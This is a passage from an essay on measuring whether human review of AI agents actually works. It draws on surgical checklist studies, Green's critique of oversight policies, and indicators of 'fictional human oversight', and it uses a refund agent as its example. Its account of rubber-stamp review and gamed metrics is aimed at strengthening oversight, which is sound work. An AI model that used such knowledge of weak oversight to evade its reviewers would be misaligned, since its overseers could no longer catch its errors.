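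The third explanation is that Ontario had less room to improve. The better argument for this is that its hospitals had long followed many of the steps on the checklist, such as marking the site of the operation. AHRQ PSNet's *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) points out that Ontario's rates before the checklist were similar to the rates that earlier studies reported after it, but this comparison is misleading. In Ontario, 61% of operations were on outpatients and a fifth were on eyes, and patients rarely die from such operations. Among patients who stayed in hospital, 1.71% died before the change and 1.58% after it. At the four hospitals in rich countries in the first study, the rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could have been chance. The two groups had different operations, so these figures don't show which hospitals were safer, but they give no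 reason to think that Ontario had nothing left to gain.

Later research hasn't settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results. Better evidence comes from a trial in two Norwegian hospitals, where surgical units started using the checklist one after another in random order. Arvid Haugen and colleagues reported in 2015 that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, although the overall fall in deaths could have been due to chance. The trial included too few units to show what a whole country should expect.

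The checklist can probably help when hospitals put work into introducing it. Ordering hospitals to use it and counting completed forms did not produce the dramatic benefit people had expected. This is only an analogy for the review of AI agents, but the shop could easily make Ontario's mistake. If it records only that reviews were completed, and the agent's error rate stays flat, it can't tell whether reviews don't help or its staff aren't doing them.

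### Green's argument against relying on oversight

A review that does little may still do harm if it makes people feel safer. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

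He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. They follow bad advice, and when they reject advice, it is often good advice. For example, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and many treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

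According to Green, the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, as long as they kept their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because it found that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green objects that a score isn't worth having if it makes no difference, and that if it does, its errors and biases matter and the judge's discretion doesn't reliably correct them.

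Oversight can also turn staff into a moral crumple zone if an agency praises its system as more objective than they are, then blames them for missing its mistakes. Green therefore wants agencies to justify a system in writing before they use it for high-stakes decisions, by showing that it suits the task, that it improves people's decisions, and that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the system without approval.

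A private shop doesn't need public approval for a refund agent, but it could run the same kind of test. Suppose employees alone get 4% of refund cases wrong, the agent alone gets 6% wrong, and the agent with a reviewer gets 5% wrong. The reviewer helps, but the shop would still make more mistakes than it did with employees alone. It might accept this to save money, but it couldn't claim that human review makes the agent as accurate as its staff.

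Researchers who want to improve oversight accept part of this criticism. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge the concern that oversight may merely legitimise imperfect systems. They respond by working out what makes oversight effective, and they group the factors that help or hinder it into the design of the system, the overseer and the surroundings. Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as one layer of risk management because it can't deal with every risk. They also want it to reduce the risks that human intervention creates, which addresses Green's point about bad overrides.

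This is a reasonable programme, but neither group has shown that oversight built this way prevents harm. Until someone does, Green has the stronger argument about who should provide the evidence. A deployer that relies on oversight to make a doubtful system safe should first show that its reviewers can catch the errors.

However, he defines oversight as a person's judgement at the moment the system produces a particular decision. The Tuesday group can change the agent, restrict it or have it switched off, so much of his evidence against human review doesn't apply to the group, but his worry about false reassurance does. Most bad refunds never reach the reviewers, so the review protects the shop only if its findings lead to changes. A director who defends a poor agent by saying "we check it every Tuesday" has misunderstood this.

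Green's remedy can become a formality too. An agency could copy its justification from the supplier's brochure, or declare that the decision isn't high-stakes, much as employers in New York could decide that the audit law didn't cover their hiring tools.

### Signs of "fictional human oversight"

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look supervised although the reviewer has no practical capacity to judge independently. She may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or a reason to object. They propose three indicators:

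- the average review time per case
- the share of planted errors that reviewers detect
- how often reviewers override the system or escalate its safety-critical recommendations.

The article also suggests checking the quality of overrides, counting reports of near misses, and finding out afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. It is a perspective piece, so it contains no new data on how common the problem is or how well the indicators reveal it.

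Review time is useful mainly for identifying cases that weren't read. A trace takes almost three minutes to read, so someone who finishes a case in forty seconds hasn't read it. A case that stays open for five minutes is much weaker evidence that someone read it, since the reviewer may have been doing something else. If an organisation rewards long review times, reviewers will keep cases open longer, whether or not they read them.

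The definition also misses some reviews that exist only on paper. In a quiet week in January, the shop's reviewers could have read all fifty traces, but out of habit they didn't. Planted errors would reveal this problem too, because they measure what reviewers catch rather than what they could catch.

The shop can find out whether reviewers can change outcomes by looking up their last ten objections and what happened to each. If none led to a change, all ten may have been mistaken, but more likely they were ignored.

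Hospitals have tried direct observation. *Quality Improvement in Surgery Combining Lean Improvement Methods with Teamwork Training* judged each use of a checklist by whether the team completed every item and whether everyone was present and took an active part. For *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist*, Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues (2018) sent independent observers into operating theatres at a university hospital in Graz on selected days and used their ratings to suggest improvements. The shop's finance manager could similarly sit in on a Tuesday without warning. The reviewers will take more care while she is there, so she should compare that day's access log with those of the weeks before. If they opened fifty traces while she watched and eight the week before, the review has become a formality.

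### Why a low override rate proves nothing

A low override rate can come from a very good agent or from reviewers who approve almost everything, and Kasneci and Kasneci warn against confusing the two. Here are three teams that each reviewed 1,000 decisions to pay or refuse a refund:

| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's wrong decisions | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions that reviewers overrode | 9 | 8 | 5 |
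| Correct decisions that reviewers overrode | 1 | 2 | 95 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 90% | 80% | 5% |
| Share of the agent's errors caught | 90% | 8% | 50% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 2 | 94 | 100 |

Teams A and B have the same override rate, but after review B has 47 times as many wrong decisions as A. Team C overrides ten times as often as either and ends up with more wrong decisions than if it had approved everything. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement with a system as a sign that nobody is really reviewing it. A team could satisfy such guidance by behaving like Team C.

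Checking the quality of overrides would expose Team C but not Team B, whose few overrides are mostly right. To find the errors Team B misses, the organisation also has to check decisions the reviewers approved, either by planting errors or by having someone else reread a random sample.

To measure the quality of overrides, the shop can sample twenty a month and mix them with twenty decisions that reviewers let stand. An employee from another team then decides all forty cases without knowing what the agent or the reviewer chose. The shop should wait about three weeks first, so that it knows which parcels arrived. The employee should still judge each decision by what the reviewer could have known at the time, because refusing to pay for a parcel that wasn't in the log was right under the policy, even if the parcel turned up later.

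### Whether findings lead to lasting repairs

A team can catch most faults and still have no effect on the agent. The organisation should therefore record when each fault first appeared in the traces, when a reviewer found it, when someone repaired it and when someone else confirmed the repair. The time from the first trace to the finding shows how well the review detects faults, and the time from the finding to the confirmed repair shows how well the organisation responds.

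The average time to close findings can be misleading if it leaves out findings that are still open. Suppose an organisation has five findings. It closed three of them after three, four and five days, and two are still open after 40 and 60 days. The average for the closed findings is four days, which looks excellent but omits the only two findings that should cause concern. The organisation can avoid this by listing every open finding with its age. It should also count a finding as open until someone has checked the repair, or people will close items to improve the figure.

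Repeat incidents show whether repairs last. If the agent starts refusing gift returns again in March, the repair may have been too narrow, or someone may have removed it. A small shop will have too few repeats to calculate a meaningful rate, but it can investigate each one. A drop in total incidents is more convincing if staff still report near misses and reviewers still catch planted errors.

### Introducing the review one team at a time

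All these figures measure how well the review runs, not whether the whole routine reduces harm. None of the main studies of agents at work (Pan and colleagues, Dhanorkar and colleagues, and He and colleagues) compared teams that had a full review routine with teams that didn't, or measured harm before and after a team introduced one.

A deployer that judges its reviews only by comparing error rates before and after they began is likely to overestimate their effect, because organisations often start reviewing after something has gone badly wrong. If an agent makes 30 errors in a typical month but happened to make 50 in March, and the reviews start in April, errors will probably fall in April even if the reviews do nothing.

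Comparing weeks with a review to weeks without one is also unreliable, because teams skip reviews when they are busy, which may be when the agent makes the most errors. Surgery has the same problem. Teams tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die, so patients whose teams completed it do better for reasons unrelated to the checklist.

A company with several teams can avoid much of this by introducing the review one team at a time, in random order, as the surgical units in Norway did. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. *Developing a framework for the ethical design and conduct of pragmatic trials* explains that every group eventually gets the new practice.

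Suppose three national teams each use their own copy of a refund agent, and each period lasts eight weeks. The table shows the share of cases with a fault of method. An asterisk marks the periods when a team already holds reviews.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 10% | 8%* | 4%* | 4%* |
| Belgium | 10% | 10% | 4%* | 4%* |
| Denmark | 10% | 10% | 6% | 4%* |

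Comparing teams within the same period shows that the reviews cut faults by two percentage points. In period 2, Austria's fault rate was two points lower than the others', and in period 3, Austria's and Belgium's were two points lower than Denmark's. Belgium's rate fell by six points, from 10% to 4%, when its reviews began, but the supplier also released a better model at the start of period 3, and Denmark's rate fell by four points without reviews.

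The random order matters because otherwise the most enthusiastic team would volunteer to go first. *Clinical Efficacy of Combined Surgical Patient Safety System* reports a staggered trial of additional surgical checklists in three hospital departments. The departments were not randomly assigned, so differences between them are more likely to have affected the result.

Someone outside the teams has to measure the faults, because a team that has just started reading traces will find more faults than a team that doesn't read any. This person should read the same number of randomly chosen cases from every team in every period, including the first, and use the same rules throughout. She can withhold ordinary findings until the trial ends, but she has to report serious harm at once.

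The teams also need separate copies of the agent. If they share one, Austria's repair in period 2 will improve Belgium's results too, and the reviews will seem less effective than they are. Similarly, Haynes and colleagues chose not to randomise operating rooms because staff in one room would have influenced practice in another.

Real figures won't be as tidy as those in the table. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 10% to 8%, an assessor would need to read about 3,300 cases with reviews and as many without, and more if errors cluster within teams. With only three teams, one bad manager could distort the result, so a company with twelve teams would learn much more.

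The refund shop has only one team, so it can't run this trial. If it has kept its old traces, it can still improve on a before-and-after comparison. It could search six months of them for payments made without a warehouse query, plot the weekly count, and mark the dates of the first review, each model update and the Christmas rush. If the count drops within days of a repair that resulted from a Tuesday meeting, and nothing else changed that week, the review probably caused the drop.
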